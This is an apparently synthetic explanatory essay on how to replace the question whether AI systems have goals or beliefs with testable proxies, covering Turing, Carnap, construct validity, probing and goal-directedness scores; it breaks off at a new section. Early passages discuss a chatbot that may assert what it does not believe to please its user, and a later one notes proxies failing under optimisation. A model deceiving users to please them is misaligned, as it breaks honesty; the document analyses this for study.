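# Testable substitutes for the question whether trained AI systems have goals or beliefs

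## The question and Turing's way of replacing it

People who use or study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often describe them as they would describe a person. They say, for example, that a model believes a file is missing or wants to please its user. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true, and part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. The original question is whether a trained system has goals or beliefs in the ordinary sense. Researchers often replace it with a proxy question, a precise question that a test can answer, such as whether attributing one belief to a system predicts many of its choices. Alan Turing made the best-known substitution of this kind in 1950, when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a question about a guessing game.

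A chatbot may agree that a statement is true, then deny it in a new conversation when the user words the question slightly differently. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and goals. They also describe two possible replies. Each conversation could produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that no single agent has contradicted itself. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could explain both answers, and in at least one conversation the model said something it did not believe.

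Some of this dispute concerns facts about the model. An experimenter can ask in a hundred different wordings whether a statement is true and count how often the answer changes, check whether it moves toward whatever the user seems to want, and look for something inside the network that stays the same while the answer varies. Suppose there is a steady internal signal, but the answers follow the user's wishes. Two people who accept all of these results may still disagree about belief. One may conclude that the model believes the statement and misreports it, while the other may reply that a signal with so little influence on what the model says is not a belief. More data of the same sort will not settle the disagreement, because they are using "believes" differently.

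### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, and people think about few of them at any given moment. As a working definition, a belief is a state that represents something as true, or as likely to some degree, and guides action accordingly. A goal is an outcome that a system organises its behaviour to bring about. Beliefs and goals explain action only in combination. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella if she also wants to stay dry, but leaves it at home if she likes getting wet.

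Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief or goal if attributing it to the system, and assuming the system is rational, helps predict its behaviour well enough. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett compared three ways of predicting what people do. One can use physics to predict a diver's path to the water, and knowledge of how bodies function to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. For most other things, one attributes beliefs and desires to a person and expects the person to act sensibly on them. For example, a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on food, and one can see the pattern in these actions by supposing she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having beliefs consists in showing such patterns, and he accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs.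 Dennett and Davidson also accepted that two incompatible sets of attributions may sometimes fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. An interpretationist therefore wants to collect a broad record of behaviour and compare how simply and accurately different attributions predict it.

Representationalism holds that having a belief or goal requires an internal state with that content and the right causal role. On Jerry Fodor's version, a representation must be ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants, not merely stored in the head. Fred Dretske started from internal states whose function is to track some feature of the world, like the magnets inside certain marine bacteria that steer them away from oxygen-rich water. He did not credit the bacteria with beliefs, since they lack an integrated set of such states and cannot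 learn by association. As evidence, a representationalist looks for an internal state that varies with the relevant fact and signs that the system reasons and acts on it.

Dispositionalism holds that believing something is tending to act as though it were true, in possible circumstances as well as actual ones. Someone who believes a claim will usually assent to it, show surprise if it turns out false, accept what follows from it and rely on it in making plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of the view with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who becomes a tax lawyer in the United States. It seems natural to grant him beliefs about tax deadlines without looking inside him. The standard difficulty is that people don't always act on their beliefs, as with a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong and kept quiet. Many later dispositionalists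 answer by counting private tendencies too, such as silent disapproval. For a dispositionalist, one answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of belief. Its behaviour across varied circumstances is more useful evidence, especially where it has no reason to hide anything or flatter the user.

The same findings about the inconsistent chatbot can therefore support different verdicts. A representationalist would count a steady internal signal as evidence of a belief, provided that the signal also has some effect. An interpretationist would ask whether "it knows the answer but wants to please" predicts the chatbot's replies better than "it has no view".

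### What training produces

A language model is a neural network, in effect a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

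Training produces the weights through many small changes meant to improve a score, called the training objective. In the first phase, the score measures how well the network predicts the next token in existing text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model. People or other AI systems rate its responses, and further training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. The weights normally stay fixed once people begin using the model.

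Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, so they change with every text while the weights do not. An instance is a model's weights together with one particular text in its context window, the stretch of text that the network can take into account at once. Two users of the same chatbot therefore deal with one model and two instances, and philosophers dispute which of these, if either, would hold a belief.

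One of the two basic tools researchers have for looking at activations is the probe, a small separate model trained to read some property off them. In the best-known example, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss at length, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. A sceptic could object that the activations might contain only the list of moves, and that a capable probe could have learned the rules and reconstructed the board from them.

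Experimenters can address that objection by steering, which means changing activations during a run and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues edited the activations that seemed to encode the state of a square, and the network then predicted moves that suited the altered board, even when they were illegal on the real one. Successful steering is evidence that the network uses the information that a probe has shown to be present.

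Probing has also produced something close to the steady signal imagined above. Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, and trained a classifier on the activations. With activations from the twelfth layer, the classifier separated unambiguous truths from falsehoods in a test set with 94 percent accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, infer that a model's wrong answers are not always due to an inability to tell true from false. That inference is reasonable, but the accuracy figure alone shows only that the information is present in the model. Representationalists would also want evidence that the model uses it.

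### Why the objective does not settle the goal

Training a language model to predict the next word does not necessarily make that its goal, or the only thing it can do. Keller and Eisenmann argue for the second point by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favours staying alive and reproducing, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Selection by a simple criterion can therefore produce complicated aims that help meet it. The comparison shows that a trained network could have such aims, but gives no reason to think that a particular network does.

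More generally, the objective leaves the matter open because training rewards outputs, and different internal procedures can produce the same outputs on the training data. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, observed this in a network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Early in training, the network had memorised its examples and scored 100 percent on them, but it did badly on new sums. Later it had learned a general method, equivalent to adding positions on a circle, and did well on both. Its performance on the training examples alone therefore could not show whether it had memorised them or learned the general method.

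The same reasoning applies to goals. A chatbot that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to please its raters will earn the same score wherever the raters can recognise the truth, but their answers will differ where the raters are mistaken. A third system might earn that score with no goal at all, through many habits, each fitted to one kind of request. Goldstein and Levinstein take this possibility seriously for current agents, because pretraining, fine-tuning, developers' instructions and users' requests all shape what an agent does, with no clear order of priority among them. An investigator who knows the training objective knows which goals to test for, but still has to test the finished system.

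### Turing's replacement

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?", which similarly mixes a question of fact with a question about words. He observed that one would normally start by defining "machine" and "think". He argued that if the definitions followed ordinary usage, one would answer the question with a survey like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He proposed replacing the question with one that met two requirements. It had to be "closely related" to the original and "expressed in relatively unambiguous words". In the same year, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published a fuller list of requirements for replacing vague concepts with exact ones.

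Turing replaced the question with the imitation game. In this game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to make the interrogator misidentify them, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he restated this question, giving the woman's part to a man and asking whether some digital computer with enough storage and speed and a suitable program could play the other part satisfactorily. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

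The typed format keeps appearance and voice out of the contest, and Turing thought that question and answer could reach almost any field of human endeavour. He also noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Machines might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do, an objection that applies to every test modelled on human performance. Turing called it "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can in fact play the game well. Passing the test was supposed to count in a machine's favour, but a machine that fails might still think in its own way.

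Turing thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he conceded that it could not be abandoned altogether, because people would disagree about whether his substitute was appropriate. Much of the rest of his paper answers people who thought it was not. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that a person who insists on this standard can never be sure that anyone else thinks either. He acknowledged that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think the mystery had to be solved before his question could be answered.

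Turing's game has met the requirement of unambiguous words less well than he hoped. A proxy question also needs a fixed procedure, and Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there are many Turing-like tests, with different judges and rules. An ordinary user having a friendly conversation may take a language model for an intelligent partner, while an expert who probes it aggressively does not. Researchers still disagree about whether language models have passed.

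### Konigsberg's objection

Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that Turing's move has a deeper fault. It made a vague question manageable, but it also allowed only behaviour to count as evidence. On Konigsberg's account, builders of AI benchmarks inherited that restriction, and the field now credits systems with reasoning or understanding because their answers are correct, without asking how the systems reached them.

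The main argument is that one output can have many causes. It may come from step-by-step reasoning, recall of a similar problem from the training data, or a shortcut based on the wording. A test that records only the output cannot show which of these produced it. Konigsberg adds that the case of other people, to which Turing appealed, is different. When someone reports pain, listeners also know that this person has a nervous system, a childhood and an evolutionary history like their own. With a machine, the inference must rest on behaviour alone. Fine-tuning weakens that inference further because raters prefer answers that seem thoughtful, so training selects for the appearance of thought that the test treats as evidence.

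This reading of Turing is partly right. He did refer to his "criterion for 'thinking'", and he expected Jefferson to accept the game as a test. But Konigsberg also has him treating a pass as settling whether the machine thinks, which fits poorly with his view that the question is close to meaningless. Rapaport takes the game to replace questions about intelligence, which fits the text better. Konigsberg's further claim, that Turing's framework leaves no room to ask whether a system reasons or merely remembers, is too strong. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his sample dialogue, an examiner tries to learn about the machine's process by asking further questions about why a line of its sonnet would not work with a different season.

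Konigsberg's own best example works in the same way. He cites experiments by Shi and colleagues, who inserted irrelevant information into school arithmetic problems and found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, and of other models fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. The experimenters changed the input and recorded the output, so this evidence is entirely behavioural, although Konigsberg counts it as evidence about process that breaks with the behavioural framework. It discredits reliance on a single fixed set of questions. In his notation, a tester who has seen outputs *o₁* to *oₙ* need consider only the mechanisms that belong to all the sets *M(o₁)* to *M(oₙ)*, and a well-chosen new question can remove some of those.

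However, questioning cannot narrow the possible explanations of a system's replies to one. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible input. In principle, it would pass any conversational test without doing anything one would call reasoning. Someone who thinks that beliefs are patterns in behaviour has little reason to look further once the pattern is established. A representationalist does have reason to look further, and on that view Konigsberg's objection succeeds against any proxy question that behaviour alone can answer.

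This argument does not succeed against proxy questions in general. A precise question about activations is as much a substitute for "does it believe this?" as a question about conversation, and researchers can record and alter a network's activations, which Turing's interrogator could not do. Konigsberg recommends such work alongside behavioural tests, which he still regards as indispensable. He also concedes a limit to his comparison with psychology, which gave up its restriction to observable behaviour in the late 1950s. Psychologists already knew that people have mental processes, but nobody yet knows whether a network's computations amount to reasoning or representation in more than a metaphorical sense. An experimenter who looks inside a network therefore still has to decide which internal state would count as a belief, and that decision is again partly about what the word means.

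## What makes a replacement question a good one

Some criteria for what counts as a belief or a goal are more useful than others. Turing asked only that his replacement question be closely related to the original and fairly unambiguous, while Carnap asked for more. Psychologists have also developed ways to check whether a test for a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, measures what its name suggests.

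### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap's method of explication replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes one of Carnap's standard examples, the everyday concept of a fish. That concept serves fishmongers well, but biologists needed a different one. Carnap called it *piscis*, which Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". This new concept excludes whales, which the older usage counted as fish. Carnap accepted such changes, even where the old usage had been clear, if the new concept was more useful to science.

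A good replacement meets four requirements, each to a sufficient degree. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, illustrates them with another of Carnap's examples, in which temperature replaces "warmer" as people judge it by touch. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. Temperature qualifies because objects that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. The new concept must also be exact, with explicit rules for its use, such as rules for reading a thermometer. It must be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that scientists can use it to state many general laws. Temperature appears, for example, in the ideal gas law, which relates it to a gas's pressure and volume. Finally, the new concept must be simple, though simplicity matters mainly for choosing between candidates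 that do well on the other three requirements.

Before choosing a new concept, one has to explain informally which use of the old word is at issue. For example, the logician Alfred Tarski gave an exact account of "true" as applied to sentences, but not as used in "true friend", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. The word "goal" also needs this kind of explanation. The goal of a delivery robot may be the purpose its makers had in mind or the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about. Because these can differ, each needs its own test.

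Trying to make a concept exact sometimes reveals that one word has been used for two concepts. Carnap found this in his own main project, which was to make exact the concept of evidence confirming a hypothesis. "*E* confirms *H*" can mean that *P(H | E)*, the probability of hypothesis *H* given evidence *E*, is above some threshold, so that *H* is now likely to be true. It can also mean that *P(H | E)* is greater than *P(H)*, the probability of *H* without that evidence, so that *E* has added some support. A medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 10 percent confirms the diagnosis in the second sense, but the patient is still probably healthy. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap's distinction removes the paradox, because some of the assumptions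 are plausible for one meaning and the rest for the other. Two people who disagree about whether a network "has a goal" may also be using the phrase for different concepts.

Carnap thought that because the old concept is inexact, no replacement could be the one correct version of it. Brun concludes that one has to judge a replacement by its purpose. The purpose also determines which requirement matters most. A developer who wants to predict what an AI agent will do in unfamiliar settings can prioritize fruitfulness and accept a few surprising classifications, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot lied should prioritize similarity. Lying ordinarily involves saying something one does not believe, so a substitute for "believe" that departs far from the ordinary sense will not show whether the chatbot lied.

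### Whether a precise substitute changes the subject

The philosopher P. F. Strawson made the best-known objection to Carnap's method in 1963. He accepted that scientists may adopt exact concepts for scientific purposes, but he thought that offering such a concept to someone puzzled by an ordinary one was like giving a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. It would "change the subject" instead of solving the problem. For example, if an object feels warm to one person and cold to another, they may wonder whether it really has either property. Showing them both the same thermometer reading doesn't answer that question. Pinder reads Strawson as setting a demanding standard for a solution, which must explain how ordinary concepts led someone to a conclusion that seems unacceptable. A new concept that never leads to that conclusion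 cannot provide the explanation.

Carnap replied that a natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices of a specimen cuts them with a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary words are vague, and disappear in a more precise language.

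Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, supports Carnap's method but finds this reply inadequate. The bacteriologist escapes criticism because her problem was never about the pocketknife, but a person who asks what belief is, in the ordinary sense, is asking about the ordinary concept, which the pocketknife stands for. Maher suggests three other ways a precise substitute can help with the original question. First, trying to state the substitute may show that the original was incomplete. For instance, the philosopher Jean Nicod claimed that seeing something that is both *F* and *G* makes it more probable that all *F* are *G*. Trying to make this claim exact shows that it depends on what else one already knows, which Nicod had not specified. Second, the substitute may have agreed with the ordinary concept in many clear cases, which is a reason to expect agreement in the next case. Third, one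 may be able to translate an argument about the substitute back into ordinary terms and see whether it is still convincing.

Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, side with Strawson. They argue that if the new concept differs considerably from the old one, an answer to the new question does not answer the old one, and if the difference is too small to affect the answer, there is no reason to replace the question. They also doubt that agreement between the two concepts in past cases is good evidence in a hard case, which may be hard because the ordinary concept has no settled application there. Their example is a machine that turns one person into two indistinguishable copies. Our concept of personal identity does not determine whether both copies are the original person, so no substitute can reveal the answer.

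This is convincing where nobody has settled how a word applies, but some questions are hard only because the evidence is out of reach. We can sensibly ask which of two furnaces is warmer, even though nobody can touch them to find out. If a thermometer has agreed with touch on bathwater, its readings give us good reason for an answer. The new concept is close to the old one here, but switching to it is still useful because it comes with a new way of finding out. Questions about trained networks involve both difficulties. A test can settle whether a chatbot will keep asserting a claim when its user would like to hear the opposite. But the question of whether to call an internal signal a "belief" when it has almost no influence on what the chatbot says is closer to the case of the copied person.

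### Checking a measure when nothing can serve as the standard

People first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with touch, yet they now trust it over touch when the two disagree. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain this change in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Different observers got the same reading from a mercury column, and thermometers revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as the nearly constant melting point of a material. Later, the kinetic theory of heat, which treats heat as the motion of particles, explained why the mercury expands. Psychologists likewise first valued Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, a psychologist would look for what was distorting their judgement or holding the child back. A measure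 of an AI system's goals could also begin by agreeing with people's intuitions about clear cases and later correct some of those intuitions, but only if researchers find comparable regularities to support it.

Cronbach and Meehl were mainly interested in tests for which no accepted standard exists. They call the attribute that a test is supposed to reflect a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect that attribute. They imagine a test, X, whose author claims that it measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) That result alone could also mean that X measures academic ambition. The investigators then find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the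 students are and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If X measured ambition, it should have correlated with career aims, so this interpretation now looks unlikely.

A measure can also agree too closely with something it is not meant to measure. Thurstone and Chave supported their scale of attitudes towards the church by showing that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. Cronbach and Meehl point out that near-perfect agreement with attendance would have counted against the scale, since some churchgoers presumably dislike the church. Similarly, investigators would learn nothing new from a measure of a network's goals that always returned the training objective.

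Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. Because every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it, they proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits, whether those use different methods or the same one. The traits should also be related to one another in roughly the same pattern whichever method is used.

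Many existing tests did badly by these standards. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of one another's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The classmates seem to have rated one another on a general good or bad impression. In a test of "social intelligence", the section on sense of humour correlated at 0.31 with the section on recognising other people's mental states, but at 0.40 with a vocabulary section from a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the results gave no support to social intelligence as a separate ability.

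The same comparison would be informative for AI systems. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly various chatbots aim to please their users and how strongly they avoid risks. For each trait, she has the chatbots describe themselves in a questionnaire and records what they choose in realistic tasks. If the two self-descriptions correlate with each other better than either does with the matching choices, the questionnaire is mostly measuring how chatbots answer questionnaires. Psychologists have often neglected such checks. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

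### Questions about AI systems

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria for judging whether a language model's internal representation counts as a belief. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues offer a framework for the question itself. They start from the form "Does S understand T?" and ask investigators to specify the system S, the target T and the account of understanding. S might be a whole class of models, one trained model, a trained model with tools such as internet access, or a model and its human user. The question "Does S pursue G?" needs the same care. For example, a chess network that chooses its moves unaided is a different system from the same network attached to a program that searches through possible continuations.

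Chen and colleagues also distinguish what constitutes understanding from what is evidence for it. They imagine two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past observations and answers 83 percent of a set of questions correctly. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76 percent. One scientist thinks that understanding consists at least partly in good performance, and prefers LOOK-UP. Another thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. The scientists agree about both systems' scores and internal workings, so more scores won't settle their disagreement until they say what they mean by understanding.

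Chen and colleagues' guide to evaluating such claims lists questions to check: which system the claim is about, whether it concerns the system's internal properties or its abilities, and whether it requires anything about the system's history or conscious experience. The remaining questions are whether the evidence is of the right type for the claim and whether the claim goes further than the evidence. The guide deliberately does not choose an account of understanding, but it makes some disagreements easier to locate. For example, someone who holds that wanting something requires feeling a desire can say, before anyone runs the experiment, that predicting behaviour, however accurately, will not be enough to show that a system wants something.

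Interpretability research also has ambiguous terms. Researchers often say that a network has learned a "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this can mean a pattern inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle, or the thing in the world that the pattern stands for, which they call the content. Asking which features a model has is therefore asking two questions, what the model represents and which activations represent it. Williams and colleagues also argue, much as Brun does about concepts, that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that a division is good if it helps researchers explain, predict and change what the network does.

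Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have debated how much freedom a precise definition may leave. In an online exchange, one of them had proposed three properties that were supposed to be enough for framing any question about a system's goals, and had given a formula for each. The properties were generalisation, explainability and efficiency. The formula for explainability measures how far a system's actions depart from those that a hypothetical goal would favour. Let *q(s, a)* be the value, according to that goal, of taking action *a* in situation *s*. At each step, one takes the value of the best available action, subtracts the value of the action the system chose, and divides the result by the value of the best action:

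(max *q* − *q* of the chosen action) / max *q*

The average over all steps is the score, and a score of 0 means that the system always did what the goal favoured.

A commenter objected that the choice of formula was arbitrary and that its results depended on choices that should make no difference. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the system chooses one worth 8. The score for that step is 2/10, or 0.2. If 90 is added to the value of every action, the goal is the same, because the order of the actions and the gaps between them are unchanged. But the score falls to 2/100, or 0.02, so the goal appears to explain the system's behaviour ten times better. The commenter concluded that if several non-equivalent formulas seem equally plausible, at least one is wrong and nobody yet understands the concept well enough to measure it. The formula is then only a proxy, like counting how often a person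 presses an approval button to find out how good an AI's actions are. Such proxies fail when someone optimises for them. Here, someone searching for the goal description with the best score would just add a huge constant to the value of every action.

The proposer first conceded that there was no proof that the three properties were sufficient, but defended the claim as a way to make research concrete. Researchers could try to answer a question about goals with the three properties and, if they failed, look for what was missing. After a private conversation, the proposer agreed with the commenter and set out to find arguments for the properties that would leave only one possible formula.

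The commenter was right about the constant, but the demand for a single formula is stricter than anything Carnap required, and the history of temperature suggests that it is too strict. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have different zeros and units, and these arbitrary choices do no harm because physicists know which statements depend on them. Water at 20 °C is hotter than water at 10 °C on both scales, but it is meaningless to call it twice as hot, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 on the Fahrenheit scale. Someone who measures goals can apply the same test by changing each arbitrary choice and reporting only the conclusions that hold under every alternative. In the formula above, dividing by the gap between the best and worst actions would remove the problem with the constant. Averaging over all steps instead of looking at the worst lapse would still be arbitrary, so a careful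 researcher would try both. The proposer's original defence also has some merit, since the commenter could find the fault only because the formula was there to examine.

### An example: does this chess network want to win?

Suppose someone asks whether a neural network that takes in a chess position and outputs a move has goals or beliefs. The table scores three possible substitutes for this question on Carnap's requirements. The scores are matters of judgement.

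| Substitute question | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it win often? | Low | High | High for results, low for moves | High |
| Does the hypothesis that it seeks wins predict its moves better than rival hypotheses? | High for an interpretationist | Medium | High | Medium |
| Does changing an internal evaluation redirect its play? | High for a representationalist | High once researchers have specified the change | High for predicting the effects of changes | Low |

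The network's win rate is easy to measure for a particular opponent and time limit. It is also fairly fruitful, because chess ratings, which are based on wins and losses, predict results against new opponents. But win rate measures skill. A beginner may lose every game despite desperately wanting to win, while a huge table of good moves would win without wanting anything, at least on most people's understanding of the word. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the measure fails to distinguish wanting to win from being good at chess.

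Comparing hypotheses about the network's moves comes closer to the original question. Rivals to the hypothesis that the network tries to win include that it tries to capture as many pieces as possible and that it imitates typical human players. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every legal move, and the better hypothesis gives higher probabilities to the moves the network actually makes. Suppose the network's moves in two positions had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 under the win-seeking hypothesis, but 0.1 and 0.5 under the piece-capturing one. Multiplying each pair gives 0.20 and 0.05, so the two moves together are four times as probable under the win-seeking hypothesis. The most useful positions are those where the hypotheses assign very different probabilities to the same move, such as one where giving up the queen forces checkmate.

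This substitute is less exact than it looks. A weak player may want to win without knowing which move wins, so the hypothesis has to include an assumption about how well the network plays. A researcher who could adjust that assumption freely after seeing the moves could explain away almost any blunder. The result also depends on which other hypotheses are compared. For example, if nobody considers that the network may be trying not to lose, the win-seeking hypothesis may fit best only because the alternatives are weak. Positions in which a player can either take a certain draw or gamble on a win would help to separate these two hypotheses.

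To ask the third question, researchers first have to find activations that track the network's chance of winning. They then edit those activations so that a poor move looks strong, and check whether the network plays it. They also need a control, because any large enough disturbance might change the move. An edit of the same size in a random direction should not make the network choose that particular move.

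An estimate of the chance of winning is more like a belief than a goal, because a network trained to lose could contain the same estimate and choose moves that lower it. The evidence for a goal is that the network consistently chooses moves that raise the estimate. The researchers must also show that the activations track the chance of winning and not the number of pieces on the board, since editing a piece count could redirect play just as effectively. The position with the queen sacrifice helps distinguish the two, because the piece count falls while the chance of winning rises.

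The comparison of hypotheses and the editing experiment use very different methods, so agreement between them would be better evidence than a second tournament. If they disagreed, that alone would not show which was at fault, as Cronbach and Meehl warned about any two tests of one construct. Suppose the network's moves fit the win-seeking hypothesis well but the edit has no effect. The researchers may have edited the wrong activations, or the network may choose its moves without using any internal evaluation. In the second case, an interpretationist could still say that the network wants to win, but a representationalist would have reason to deny it.

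## Measuring goals from behaviour

A behavioural measure of goals tests how well researchers can predict what a system does by assuming that it pursues some goal *U*. As with the chess network, the result depends on which rival explanations they consider and what mistakes they expect a goal-seeker to make.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares predicting a system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with predicting it as an agent, which pursues a goal. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, since a desire to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. A device description of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo would have to list a huge number of weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at the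 game of go", is short.

They tested the idea on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device hypotheses were rules that pick the next move from the last move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. Under their agent hypotheses, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. They gave the two kinds of hypothesis equal odds at the start, then updated the odds by how probable each kind made the triangle's path. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypotheses did. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, but one that ran in circles for 25 steps counted as a device.

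On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation was much more probable if the agent hypotheses allowed the goal to change along the way, but the device explanation was more probable if they allowed only fixed goals. Orseau and colleagues call their probabilities subjective because they depend on the observer's background knowledge.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a related ratio. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They generate policies by two methods, the first of which favours goal-directed policies more than the second. They then divide the probability that the first method produces the observed policy by the probability that the second does.

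### A score for the mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much assuming that a system pursues a goal improves predictions of its actions, compared with assuming that it chooses them at random.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, represents the goal. It gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if not.

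The first step in calculating MEG is to work out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. A mouse that wants cheese may still be bad at finding it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal and that level of success. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × *u*), where *u* is the action's expected utility and *β* expresses how reliably the mouse picks the better action. If *β* is 0, the mouse moves at random. If *β* is about 0.69, it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and as *β* grows, this share approaches 100 percent.

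The score is then:

MEG = the highest value, over all *β*, of the average of [log₂ *p*(*d* | *s*) − log₂ (1/*k*)]

Here *p*(*d* | *s*) is the probability, under the goal hypothesis, of the action *d* that the system took in situation *s*, and *k* is the number of available actions. If the system makes several decisions in a row, one adds their terms before averaging. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits.

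If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, its choices have an average log probability of 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72, under the best goal hypothesis. The average under random choice is −1, so the score is the difference, 0.28.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Average log₂ probability, goal hypothesis | Average log₂ probability, random choice | Score (bits) |
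|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.72 | −1 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The result in the last row arises because the formula allows *β* to be negative, and a mouse that always avoids the cheese is just as predictable from the cheese's position as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign in front of the score of any system that does worse than chance.

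The score measures how much evidence each run provides. If the mouse moves towards the cheese in 8 trials out of 10, this result is about 7 times as probable under the best goal hypothesis as under random choice. For 80 trials out of 100, it is over 200 million times as probable. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and available actions, so a high score in a large environment does not mean a system is more strongly goal-directed than the mouse.

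MEG avoids a fault in the formula from the online exchange, whose result changed when someone added 90 to the value of every action. In MEG, adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, and doubling every utility while halving *β* doesn't change the predictions.

### When nobody knows the goal

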